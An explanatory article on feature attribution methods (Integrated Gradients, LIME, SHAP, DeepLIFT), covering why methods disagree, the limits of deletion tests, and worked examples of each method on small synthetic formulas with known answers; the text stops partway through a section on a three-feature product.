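# Testing Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP on synthetic tasks with known answers

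## What feature attribution is and why it is tested on artificial tasks

Feature attribution explains individual predictions of a machine-learning model. It treats the model as a function that takes a list of numbers, called features, and returns a score, such as the probability that a patient has the flu. A feature can be a table column, a pixel, a word or a time step in a recording. An attribution method takes a trained model and one input, and returns one number per feature. This number, called the feature's attribution, represents its contribution to that prediction. With most methods, a positive attribution means that the feature raised the output, and a negative one means that it lowered the output.

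*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced the attribution method LIME, gives the example of a model that diagnoses flu. For one patient, sneezing and headache get scores in favour of the diagnosis, and the absence of fatigue gets a score against it. The explanation is "local" because another patient would get a different list from the same model. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with global methods. In a model that predicts deaths in critical care, a global method gives age one importance for the whole model, while a local method gives age a separate score for each patient. Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP, three of the most widely used methods, are all local, and all explain a model after training, when its weights no longer change.

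People want such scores mostly because a model can be right for bad reasons. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2022) describes a network that learns to detect cancer from X-rays from two hospitals. One is a specialised cancer centre, so its X-rays show cancer much more often, and they also have a small timestamp in the corner. A network can perform well by using the timestamp. If an attribution method gives that corner the highest scores, a person can catch the fault before anyone relies on the model.

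Some evidence suggests that attributions help people notice a model's faults. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. At first, 10 of the 27 trusted the model, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. But the experimenters had planted the fault, so they knew that the explanations had identified the right feature. Nobody knows this about a real X-ray model, and an attribution method that missed the timestamp would leave users more confident in the model than before.

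### Two families of methods

Gradient-based methods compute attributions from the model's derivatives, which measure how fast the output changes when a feature changes slightly. Integrated Gradients adds up these derivatives along a line from a reference input to the input under study. The reference input stands for "feature absent" and is often all zeros.

Perturbation-based methods change the input and observe how the output changes, so they need no derivatives. LIME fits a simple linear model to the outputs for many altered copies of the input. KernelSHAP, the general-purpose version of SHAP, uses altered copies to estimate each feature's average contribution as features are added to the input one at a time.

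### Methods disagree about the same prediction

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), the paper that introduced Integrated Gradients, compares two attribution methods on a model that returns the smaller of two numbers. The output is 1 for the input (1, 3) and 0 for the reference input (0, 0), so each method has one unit of credit to divide between the two numbers. Integrated Gradients follows the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 3). The first number is always the smaller one along this line, so only it affects the output, and it gets the whole unit. The Shapley value, the quantity from game theory that SHAP estimates, is a feature's average contribution over all orders in which the features can be added. In this example the output stays at 0 until both numbers have been added, so the number added second gets the whole unit for that order. Each number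 comes second in one of the two orders, so each gets one half on average.

Both calculations are correct. Sundararajan and colleagues themselves say that preferring one result over the other is "somewhat subjective". In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics behind these methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) trace many such conflicts to people using the same word, "importance", for the different quantities the methods compute.

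Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, found that attribution methods also disagree in practice, on models with more than two features. They interviewed 25 data scientists who use attribution methods at work, and 21 said they had often run into methods that disagreed about the same prediction. They then ran six methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients, on models for four real datasets. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants with only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders (a negative rank correlation) for multiple defendants. The methods disagreed more on news text. When the researchers compared each method's 11 top-scored words, most pairs of methods had fewer than a tenth of the words in the same position.

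On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP both scored whole patches of the image and agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, another gradient-based method, scored individual pixels and had a correlation of 0.001. Part of the disagreement between methods may therefore come from how finely the input is divided, a choice that has little to do with a method's merits.

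In a follow-up survey, Krishna and colleagues asked practitioners what they do when two methods conflict. In 86% of the responses, practitioners either described an arbitrary rule, such as going with a favourite method, or said they did not know what to do.

This disagreement is easy to confuse with another kind, in which the method stays the same but the models differ. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) uses SHAP throughout to compare models that make the same predictions. The scores can differ without any error, since two models can reach the same prediction from different features.

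### Real data comes without an answer key

No list of correct scores exists for a network trained on real data, so when attribution methods disagree, researchers can't compare each one with the right answer. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) points out that writing such a list would require knowing the model's internal reasoning. People want attribution methods because they lack that knowledge.

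Human judgement is a poor substitute for a known answer. Suppose that a heatmap for the X-ray network highlights the corner of the image and leaves the lungs blank. A radiologist would find this absurd, but the heatmap may be right, because the network may actually rely on the corner. An odd explanation can come from a bad method or a bad model, and we can't tell which by inspecting the heatmap. Boxes that people draw around the object in a photograph have the same problem. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a picture of a cabbage butterfly in which Integrated Gradients also highlighted the leaf, which may well have helped the network.

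Researchers have therefore devised many indirect ways to evaluate explanations. Dembinsky and colleagues reviewed 362 publications that propose such methods, sorted the methods into 41 groups, and found no consensus on when to use each.

### Why deleting the top features is only an indirect check

The most popular of these checks is the deletion test. The tester replaces features with a neutral value, a few at a time, starting with those with the highest attributions, and watches the model's output. If the attributions are good, the output should fall quickly. The test seems intuitive and doesn't require knowing the correct attributions.

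A photograph with several hundred pixels blacked out is no longer much like a photograph. The network's output may fall because it has lost information it relied on, or because the input now resembles nothing in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues gave up on empirical tests partly for this reason. No test they could think of could distinguish between side effects of altering the data, faults in the model and faults in the attribution method.

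Redundancy causes a separate failure, which would remain even if deleting a feature had no side effects. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs 1 when either of two features is on. If both are on, deleting the first leaves the output at 1, and then deleting the second drops it to 0. The test therefore assigns all the importance to the second feature and none to the first. Deleting them in the opposite order would reverse the result.

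The ranking of attribution methods can also depend on the neutral value that replaces the deleted features. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ran the deletion test on more than 15 methods, using a standard image network and over 2,000 photographs. They changed only what replaced the deleted pixels, and the ranking changed. They also proved that in linear models the choice of replacement determines which methods score best. For example, in the model $3x_1 + x_2$ with input (1, 5), setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output by 3 and setting $x_2$ to zero lowers it by 5. A method that ranks features by weight times value puts $x_2$ first, so it does best. If the test instead adds a random number between 0 and 1 to a feature, the same number changes the output three times as much when added to $x_1$ as when added to $x_2$, whatever their current values. A method that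 ranks features by weight alone then does best. In Picard and colleagues' proofs, Integrated Gradients is one of the optimal methods when features are replaced by zero, and the plain gradient is optimal when noise is added.

The reverse test starts from an empty image and adds the top-scored pixels back. It gave steadier rankings in the same experiments, but 80% of its score came from images far outside the normal range of the data, so the steadiness means little.

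Hooker and colleagues, as Sarpong and Commey describe, proposed deleting the top-scored features from the whole dataset, training a new model on what is left, and measuring how much accuracy drops. This deals with the unnatural inputs because the new model is trained on the altered images, but it requires many training runs. It also tests a different model from the one that needed explaining. Zhou and colleagues note that if the old model relied on one feature and the new one does equally well with another, the test will reject a correct attribution.

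In *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) tested four checks used to evaluate explanations, all of which work by altering the input. They trained decision trees on synthetic images of circles, squares and crosses. A decision tree reaches each prediction by checking one pixel after another, so anyone can read off which pixels it checked. This known explanation should have received a perfect score, but even the best of the four checks was off by 30%. Some of that error may come from the known explanation itself. The pixels on the tree's path are certain, but the amount of credit for each came from a statistic of how well the pixel splits the data, which is not quite the same as its effect on one prediction.

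### A feature that the formula never uses

The alternative is to build a task in which the right answer is known before any method runs. Researchers call that answer the ground truth. The simplest version takes one line. Extend the earlier model to three features:

$$f(x_1, x_2, x_3) = \min(x_1, x_2)$$

The third feature, $x_3$, is part of the input, but the formula never uses it. At the input (1, 3, 7), Integrated Gradients gives the scores (1, 0, 0) and the Shapley value gives (½, ½, 0). People can disagree about which of these divides the credit better. But a method that returned (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) would be wrong, even though its scores also add up to 1 and would look reasonable on a heatmap. Changing $x_3$ never changes the output, so any nonzero score for it is an error, however the credit should be shared between the other two features.

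This is why so many tests include features that the model doesn't use. Zhou and colleagues argue that although LIME and SHAP define attribution differently, both would give "undeniably bad" explanations if they highlighted features that the model ignores. Sundararajan and colleagues require, as one of their axioms, that any attribution method give unused variables a score of zero. Integrated Gradients satisfies this axiom by construction, while Sarpong and Commey rate LIME as only partly satisfying it.

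Testing attribution methods against known answers is about as old as LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues trained simple classifiers of product reviews that used at most 10 words for any one review, and found that LIME identified over 90% of those words on average. This figure measures recall, so it ignores any unused words that a method adds, which is the error that the three-feature formula shows. Haufe and colleagues complain that the LIME paper never defines which features would be correct. That is slightly harsh, because this experiment does provide a correct set of words, though not correct scores for them.

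*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025), a later test suite, pairs each synthetic dataset with a network whose weights are set by hand, because a network trained on data from a formula may learn something other than the formula. In one task, some features add the same amount to the score of every class. The network's final step turns the scores into probabilities and cancels any amount added equally to all of them, so these features enter the computation but don't affect the prediction. A good attribution method should therefore assign them no importance.

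### Two meanings of "correct"

So far, "correct" has meant faithful to the function, so a feature deserves a score if the model's output depends on it. The word also has a second meaning in the literature, in which a feature deserves a score if it is statistically related to the label, the true answer that the model was trained to predict. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) describe both meanings in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* and adopt the first. Haufe and colleagues want attributions to meet at least the second, so that a non-zero attribution indicates a statistical association with the label.

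Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the two meanings suit different users. A person refused a loan wants to know how the bank's model used their application. A biologist who fits a model to gene measurements wants to know which genes are associated with the response to a drug, and cares little about the model itself. Chen and colleagues also use real health records to show that the two meanings can lead to different scores. They trained a model to predict death within five years from four features, leaving out body mass index. One version of the Shapley value gave body mass index a score of zero because the model does not use it, while another gave it a nonzero score because it is correlated with features the model does use.

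The two meanings of relevance can also differ in the three-feature formula. If the designer draws $x_3$ independently of $x_1$ and $x_2$, it is irrelevant in both senses, so any nonzero score for it is an error. But if $x_3$ tends to rise when $x_1$ and $x_2$ do, it carries information about the label even though the formula never uses it, and the designer has to state which meaning the test applies.

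## How gradients and Integrated Gradients assign scores

A model with three features and one multiplication is enough to show how the gradient-based methods differ:

$$f(a, b, c) = 2a + 3bc$$

The output is 5 at the input (1, 1, 1) and 0 at the reference input (0, 0, 0). Of the 5 units, 2 clearly belong to $a$. The other 3 come from $b$ and $c$ together, and the methods differ in how they score them. $b$ and $c$ interact, meaning that the effect of $b$ depends on the value of $c$, and their product is zero if either is zero.

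### The gradient

The gradient is the list of the model's partial derivatives, one per feature. In the example, the derivatives are 2 for $a$, $3c$ for $b$ and $3b$ for $c$, so the gradient at (1, 1, 1) is (2, 3, 3). Raising $b$ from 1 to 1.01 with $a$ and $c$ held fixed would raise the output by 0.03.

The gradient takes little computation. The software that trains neural networks already computes derivatives by working backward from the output, layer by layer, and one backward pass gives the derivatives for all features. But the method needs access to those derivatives, so it can't explain a model that people can reach only through a web service that returns predictions. It is also useless for a decision tree, whose output changes in jumps and has a slope of zero between them.

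A gradient measures how a model's output responds to small changes around the current input, not how much each feature contributed to that output. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) illustrate this with a model that predicts someone's capital in ten years from two investments, as $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so the next dollar should go into the second investment. But if the investor has put \$100,000 into the first and \$1,000 into the second, the final capital is \$115,000, of which \$105,000 comes from the first.

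In a linear model like this one, the gradient is the list of weights. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) points out that the gradient therefore doesn't depend on the input. Every investor would get the same two scores, whatever they had invested.

### Input times gradient

The obvious fix is to multiply each derivative by the feature's value. For the two investments, this gives $105,000 and $10,000, which add up to the final capital. Ancona and colleagues trace the method to *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) and note that it was first meant to sharpen heatmaps.

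Multiplying the gradient by the input (1, 1, 1) doesn't change it, so the scores are again (2, 3, 3). The two methods give different scores at other inputs, such as (1, 2, 1), where the gradient is (2, 3, 6) and input times gradient is (2, 6, 6).

The scores at (1, 1, 1) add up to 8, although the output is 5, because the method counts the product twice. The derivative for $b$ is computed with $c$ at its full value, so $b$ gets credit for all 3 units, and $c$ then gets credit for the same 3 units. A product of three features would be counted three times.

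Still, the 3 for $b$ matches the effect of removing it, since setting $b$ to zero lowers the output from 5 to 2. Setting $c$ to zero also lowers the output by 3, and so does setting both to zero. No set of scores can match all three effects, because the scores for $b$ and $c$ would each have to be 3 and also add up to 3. Ancona and colleagues proved this more generally for the methods they compared, which included input times gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. Unless the model behaves linearly, none of them gives scores that match the effect of removing every possible group of features.

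So no method's scores can match both the effect of each single removal and the total in this example. Input times gradient gives the correct effect of removing each feature alone, but its scores don't add up to the correct total. Its scores match the single removals because the formula is linear in each feature when the others are held fixed. In a model that curves, the gradient at the input may not accurately predict the effect of removing a feature.

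### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients also needs a reference input $x'$. It explains the change in output between $x'$ and the actual input $x$, and its scores add up to that change.

The user has to choose the reference. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one that carries no signal of its own and gives a model output close to zero, so that the scores divide up the output itself. For image models they use a black image. For text models they replace each word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the network, with zeros. No real text has all-zero embeddings, but training tends to give unimportant words embeddings close to zero, so they treat an all-zero embedding as a completely unimportant word. Lee and colleagues used a blank token in their text test instead because they considered it more natural.

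Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, suggest that users choose a reference by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For DNA sequences, they used a reference with the background frequencies of the four letters at every position. The choice of reference can greatly change the scores for the same model and input.

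Given a reference, the calculation has four steps:

1. Draw a straight line from the reference to the input. In the example, the points on it are $(\alpha, \alpha, \alpha)$, with $\alpha$ running from 0 to 1.
2. Compute the gradient at each point on the line. Here it is $(2, 3\alpha, 3\alpha)$.
3. Average each derivative over the line. The derivative for $a$ is always 2. The derivatives for $b$ and $c$ rise steadily from 0 to 3, so their average is 1.5.
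4. Multiply each average by the distance that the feature travelled, which is 1 for all three.

The scores are (2, 1.5, 1.5), and they add up to 5. In general, the score of feature $i$ is

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Each score is a feature's share of the change in the model's output from the reference. This can differ from the effect of removing the feature. For example, $b$ scores 1.5, but removing it lowers the output by 3.

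The even split between $b$ and $c$ follows from a rule in *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2020). Integrated Gradients divides each product term among its features in proportion to their powers. In $3bc$, both features have power 1, so each gets half. If the term were $3b^2c$, $b$ would get 2 and $c$ would get 1.

Integrated Gradients uses a straight line so that $b$ and $c$, which play identical roles in the formula, get equal scores. Suppose the path raised $b$ to 1 first and only then raised $c$. While $b$ rises, $c$ is still zero, so the derivative for $b$ is zero and $b$ gets a score of zero. Then $c$ gets all 3 units. Raising $c$ first would reverse the scores, and the total would be 5 either way. It's hard to defend giving all 3 units to one feature and none to the other. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that, among methods that follow a single path,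 only the straight line always gives equal scores to two features with the same role and the same values. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) identifies Integrated Gradients as the Aumann–Shapley method for sharing costs, which was already known in economics.

### Why the scores add up

Completeness is the property that the attributions sum to $f(x) - f(x')$. The proof for Integrated Gradients takes three lines. Let $g(\alpha)$ be the model's output at the point $\alpha$ on the line, so that $g(0) = f(x')$ and $g(1) = f(x)$. By the chain rule,

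$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives $g(1) - g(0) = f(x) - f(x')$ on the left and the sum of the Integrated Gradients scores on the right. In the example, $g(\alpha) = 2\alpha + 3\alpha^2$, so $g'(\alpha) = 2 + 3\alpha + 3\alpha$, and the three terms integrate to 2, 1.5 and 1.5.

The proof requires derivatives along the line. Many networks have kinks, where no derivative exists, but the line normally crosses them at isolated points, which don't affect the integral.

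Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not how it is divided among the features. In the example, the scores (0, 0, 5) would satisfy completeness but be absurd. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that completeness also guarantees a nonzero score for a feature if it is the only one that differs from the reference and the output changes. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) corrects this claim. The guarantee holds for Integrated Gradients because the factor $x_i - x'_i$ gives every unchanged feature a score of zero, so the changed feature receives the whole change in output. It fails for attribution methods in general, since a complete method could assign the whole change to an unchanged feature.

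### How many steps the sum needs

A computer can't evaluate the gradient at every point on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues replace the integral with an average over $m$ evenly spaced points, the last of which is the input itself. For the example this gives $b$ and $c$ a score of $1.5(1 + 1/m)$ each:

| Steps | Score of $a$ | Score of $b$ | Score of $c$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
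| 2 | 2 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 2 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 2 | 1.515 | 1.515 | 5.03 |
| Exact integral | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 5 |

Sarpong and Commey note that with one step and an all-zero reference, the method is the same as input times gradient. The score also depends on where the points are placed along the line. A single point at the middle would give exactly 1.5 here because the derivative rises linearly, but derivatives in real networks rarely change so regularly.

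Each step requires one gradient computation. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, $f(x) - f(x')$. They advise users to check the total against this value and add steps if the two don't match. Their translation network needed 100 to 1,000 steps because it was highly nonlinear.

The number of integration steps needed varies similarly in later work. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) uses similar numerical integration to score routes through an image network, and its total was off by less than 1% with only eight steps. Language models need far more steps. In *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025), Falcon, Llama and Mistral settled at around 500, while the researchers used 1,000 for Qwen. *XU-RS* (2026), which compares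 a prompt with 128 references, uses 512 points for most of them and 2,048 for the other five, or 73,216 gradient evaluations in all. A test that runs Integrated Gradients on a language model with 50 steps may therefore be measuring a poor approximation of the method.

Checking the total catches most such failures, but not all. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap in the total equals the numerical error of the integral for all features combined, so errors in individual features can cancel. For $b^2 - c^2$ at (1, 1) with a zero reference, the exact scores are 1 and −1. A single step gives 2 and −2, twice the exact scores, but these still add up to the correct total of 0.

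### DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP

DeepLIFT, by Shrikumar and colleagues, is designed to produce the same total with a single backward pass. It runs the network on both the input and the reference and records how each unit's activation differs between them. An ordinary gradient uses each unit's slope at the input, but DeepLIFT's Rescale rule uses an average slope, the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input. Ancona and colleagues found that this rule usually gives scores close to those of Integrated Gradients, but that it loses completeness when a network multiplies features together.

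In the example, if a network multiplies $b$ by $c$ directly, DeepLIFT in Ancona and colleagues' formulation gives (2, 3, 3), which sums to 8. If the network builds the same product out of squares, as $\tfrac{1}{2}[(b+c)^2 - b^2 - c^2]$, the Rescale rule gives (2, 1.5, 1.5). Sundararajan and colleagues object to DeepLIFT because two networks with identical outputs for every input can get different scores. Integrated Gradients avoids this because it uses only the derivatives of the overall function. DeepLIFT also has a second rule, RevealCancel, which treats positive and negative contributions separately. For the model that returns the smaller of two numbers, RevealCancel gives each number half the credit, while Rescale gives all of it to the smaller one.

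The software that implements a scoring rule can affect the results as much as the rule itself. Lee and colleagues ran DeepLIFT from Captum, a widely used library of attribution methods, on their task in which some features add the same amount to every class. Its average error was 62.9 on networks where an error of 0 was possible. Shrikumar and colleagues had recommended scoring the class outputs before the network turns them into probabilities, then subtracting the average contribution across classes. Captum subtracted this average only for scores computed on the probabilities. After Lee and colleagues corrected this, the error fell to 0.

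GradientSHAP replaces the single reference with many. It builds on expected gradients, which *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (Erion, Janizek and colleagues, 2019) defines as the average of Integrated Gradients over references drawn from the data. GradientSHAP picks a random reference and a random point on the line from it to the input, multiplies the gradient at that point by the difference between input and reference, and averages the results over many draws. Sampling one point per reference works well, according to *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), because the difference between input and reference stays constant along a straight line.

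Suppose half the data in the example sits at (0, 0, 0) and half at (1, 1, 1). References from the second half equal the input and contribute nothing, so the scores approach (1, 0.75, 0.75). They add up to 2.5, which is this prediction, 5, minus the model's average output over the references, and each score is a share of that difference.

Captum's version also adds random noise to the input before each draw. According to Captum's *attribution algorithms* page, the result approximates SHAP values if the features are independent and the explanation model is linear between the input and the references. The product $3bc$ breaks the second condition, so despite its name, GradientSHAP is not guaranteed to approximate SHAP values for models with interactions.

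## How LIME and SHAP assign scores

Perturbation-based methods need only the model's outputs. Take the same example, $f(a, b, c) = 2a + 3bc$, with the input (1, 1, 1) and the reference input (0, 0, 0). Each feature can be on, with its value from the input, or off, with its value from the reference. A mask is a list of which features are on, and three features have eight masks:

| Features on | none | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | $a, b$ | $a, c$ | $b, c$ | all |
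|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Ablation, LIME and SHAP all compute their scores from outputs like these. They differ in which masks they use and how much weight they give each one.

### Removing one feature at a time

Single-feature ablation switches off one feature at a time and records how far the output drops. Switching off $a$ lowers the output from 5 to 3, and switching off $b$ or $c$ lowers it to 2, so the scores are (2, 3, 3). Like input times gradient, ablation counts the product twice. A model with 100 features takes 101 runs. On images, the method covers one patch at a time and is usually called occlusion.

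Redundant features cause the opposite error. The earlier model outputs 1 when either of two features is on. If both are on, ablation gives each a score of 0 because it never tries the mask that turns both off, which is the only one that would change the output.

### LIME

LIME uses masks with any number of features off. Ribeiro and colleagues describe four steps:

1. Draw random masks. Both the number of features that stay on and the choice of features are random.
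2. Build the altered input for each mask and run the model on it. For text, this means deleting words. For images, it means greying out patches.
3. Give each altered input a weight that shrinks with its distance $D$ from the original, $\pi = \exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$. The number $\sigma$ is the kernel width.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the outputs from the masks. Its coefficients are the attributions.

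If $z_i$ is 1 when feature $i$ is on and 0 when it is off, the fit chooses the coefficients $w$ that minimise

$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\Big[f(z) - \big(w_0 + \sum_i w_i z_i\big)\Big]^2$$

where $f(z)$ is the model's output for mask $z$.

The simplest case uses each of the eight masks once, with equal weights. Each coefficient is then the average output with the feature on minus the average output with it off. For $b$ these averages are 2.5 and 1, so $b$ scores 1.5. The scores are (2, 1.5, 1.5), the same as Integrated Gradients gives, and the intercept $w_0$ is −0.75.

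The intercept is a sign that the fit is imperfect. At the input, the linear model predicts −0.75 + 5 = 4.25, while the real output is 5. At the reference, it predicts −0.75 instead of 0. A linear formula can't reproduce a product, so LIME spreads the error over all the masks. Its scores satisfy completeness here, but the method doesn't guarantee this.

### How LIME's settings change its scores

The kernel width has the largest effect in this example. Suppose that each feature switched off multiplies a mask's weight by $r$. Then $b$ and $c$ each score $3/(1+r)$, while $a$ always scores 2:

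| Weight factor $r$ | Score of $a$ | Score of $b$ | Score of $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (all masks equal) | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1/10 | 2 | 2.73 | 2.73 |
| approaching 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

For the same model and input, LIME ranks $a$ as the most important feature with a wide kernel and the least important with a narrow one. As the kernel narrows, LIME's scores approach those from ablation.

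Regularisation adds a penalty for large coefficients. LIME's software for tables uses a ridge penalty of strength 1, which shrinks all coefficients towards zero. If LIME had only the eight equally weighted masks, this penalty would shrink every score by a third, to (1.33, 1, 1). With the default 5,000 samples, it would shrink them by less than 0.1%. The shrinkage grows if a narrow kernel gives most samples weights near zero, because the penalty then outweighs the data.

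Ribeiro and colleagues also limit how many features an explanation can contain. They choose $K$ features with the lasso, a kind of regression that sets small coefficients to exactly zero, and then fit the linear model to those features alone. With $K = 1$, the example's scores would be (2, 0, 0). LIME can therefore give a score of zero to a feature the model uses, because that feature was not among the $K$ chosen.

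The number of samples affects how much the scores vary between runs, and *GLIME* (2023) proves convergence only for a sample count that grows exponentially with the number of features. More samples take more time. Using 5,000 samples, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a random forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop, but explaining each prediction of an image network took about ten minutes.

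For images, the user also chooses the superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels that LIME switches on and off together. If $b$ and $c$ were pixels in the same patch, the model would be exactly linear in $a$ and the patch, so LIME would give 2 to $a$ and 3 to the patch, with an intercept of 0. LIME would no longer have to divide the product between $b$ and $c$, but the patch's score wouldn't show how much each pixel contributed. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) shows that for smooth models, a patch's score resembles the sum of the Integrated Gradients scores of its pixels.

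Some model behaviour can't be explained by scoring patches, however the image is divided. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". Greying out one patch leaves the rest of the photograph sepia, so no patch scores much higher than the others.

### What LIME recovers from a linear function

LIME fits linear functions, so a linear function is its easiest test. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) analyzes this case for a slightly simplified version of LIME for tabular data. It shows that, with enough samples, each coefficient LIME returns is proportional to the function's partial derivative for that feature. Features the function doesn't use therefore score zero, apart from sampling noise.

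However, the constant of proportionality differs between features. In one experiment, the function was $10x_1 - 10x_2$ and the input had eight more features that the function ignored. LIME correctly gave all eight a score near zero, but it gave $x_1$ about 11.4 and $x_2$ about −4.1, although their weights have the same size. When Garreau and von Luxburg changed the kernel width from 1 to 0.53, the score of $x_2$ disappeared. They advise against reading much into the size of the coefficients.

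The cause is discretisation, which LIME uses on tabular data instead of a reference input. By default, LIME divides each feature's range into four bins with equal numbers of training rows. To create each altered input, it draws a random bin for each feature, then a random value within that bin. The mask records only whether the bin contains the original value. A coefficient therefore measures the effect of being in the original value's bin rather than in another one.

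In a follow-up on the default software, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, derived the exact scores for a linear function with weights $w_j$:

$$\text{score}_j = w_j \times \big(\text{mean of } x_j \text{ in its own bin} - \text{average of its means in the other bins}\big)$$

Suppose a feature is spread evenly between −10 and 10 and its value is 1. The four bins have means of −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5, and the value 1 falls in the third. The other three means average −0.83, so the score is $3.33w_j$. A value of 4 would get the same score because it falls in the same bin, while a value of −1 would get $-3.33w_j$.

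With five bins, the means are −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8, and the value 1 falls in the middle bin. The other four means average 0, so the score is 0 however large the weight is. Garreau and von Luxburg confirmed this in an experiment with ten features, where changing from four bins to five brought every score close to zero. The kernel width doesn't affect the default software's scores for linear functions, but it does for other functions. For a nonlinear model of wine data, changing the width reversed the sign of one feature's score.

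LIME reliably gives near-zero scores to features that a linear function doesn't use, but it can also give near-zero scores to features that the function uses. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that the default LIME software also gives near-zero scores to unused features in nonlinear models.

Users can also switch the bins off. LIME then returns slopes, while SHAP returns contributions, which causes trouble in tests. Slopes differ from contributions in the same way that the gradient differs from input times gradient in the example of the two investments. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, point out that two earlier tests took the weights of a linear model as the correct scores for both methods. In their own comparison, they first convert the scores. They divide each LIME coefficient by the feature's standard deviation,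 because LIME standardises the data before fitting, and multiply it by the feature's value. They add the average contribution back to the SHAP scores, which are relative to the average prediction.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value averages each feature's contribution over all orders of switching the features on, and the example has six. Switching on $a$ always adds 2. Switching on $b$ adds 3 if $c$ is already on and nothing otherwise, and $c$ comes before $b$ in three of the six orders. The scores for $(a, b, c)$ are therefore (2, 1.5, 1.5).

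The usual formula groups together the orders in which the same set of features, $S$, comes before feature $i$:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all $d$ features, and $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are on. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. For $b$, this share is 1/6 for the set $\{c\}$ and 1/3 for $\{a, c\}$. Adding $b$ to either set raises the output by 3. Adding it to the other two sets changes nothing because they lack $c$, so $b$'s score is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5.

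Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP, argue for these scores from three properties:

- Local accuracy: this is completeness under another name.
- Missingness: a feature that is already absent from the input scores zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much to every set of other features as before, its score doesn't fall.

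"A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions" shows that among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of feature scores, only Shapley values satisfy local accuracy, missingness and consistency. LIME's usual settings violate local accuracy, consistency or both. But the proof takes as given the outputs $v(S)$, the model's output when only the features in $S$ are on. Two people who define "off" differently can both compute Shapley values and get different scores.

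Lundberg and Lee also asked people to divide the credit. One group of 30 considered a sickness score that is 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 otherwise. For a patient with both, the first symptom added contributes 5 and the second takes away 3, so each symptom's Shapley value, averaged over the two orders, is 1. Ablation would give each symptom −3, since removing either one raises the score from 2 to 5. People's answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with LIME. This is evidence that Shapley values match people's sense of a fair division, but it doesn't show that they describe how a model computes its output.

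### A product of three features

In the example so far, the unweighted linear fit matches the Shapley value only because at most two features interact. The two methods give different scores for the model $f(a, b, c) = abc$, which outputs 1 at (1, 1, 1) and 0 for the other seven masks.

Ablation gives each feature a score of 1, because switching off any one of them removes the whole output. Each feature's Shapley value is 1/3, because only the last feature switched on adds to the output, and each feature comes last in two of the six orders. The unweighted fit gives each feature 1/4, which is the average output with the feature on (1/4) minus the average with it off (0).

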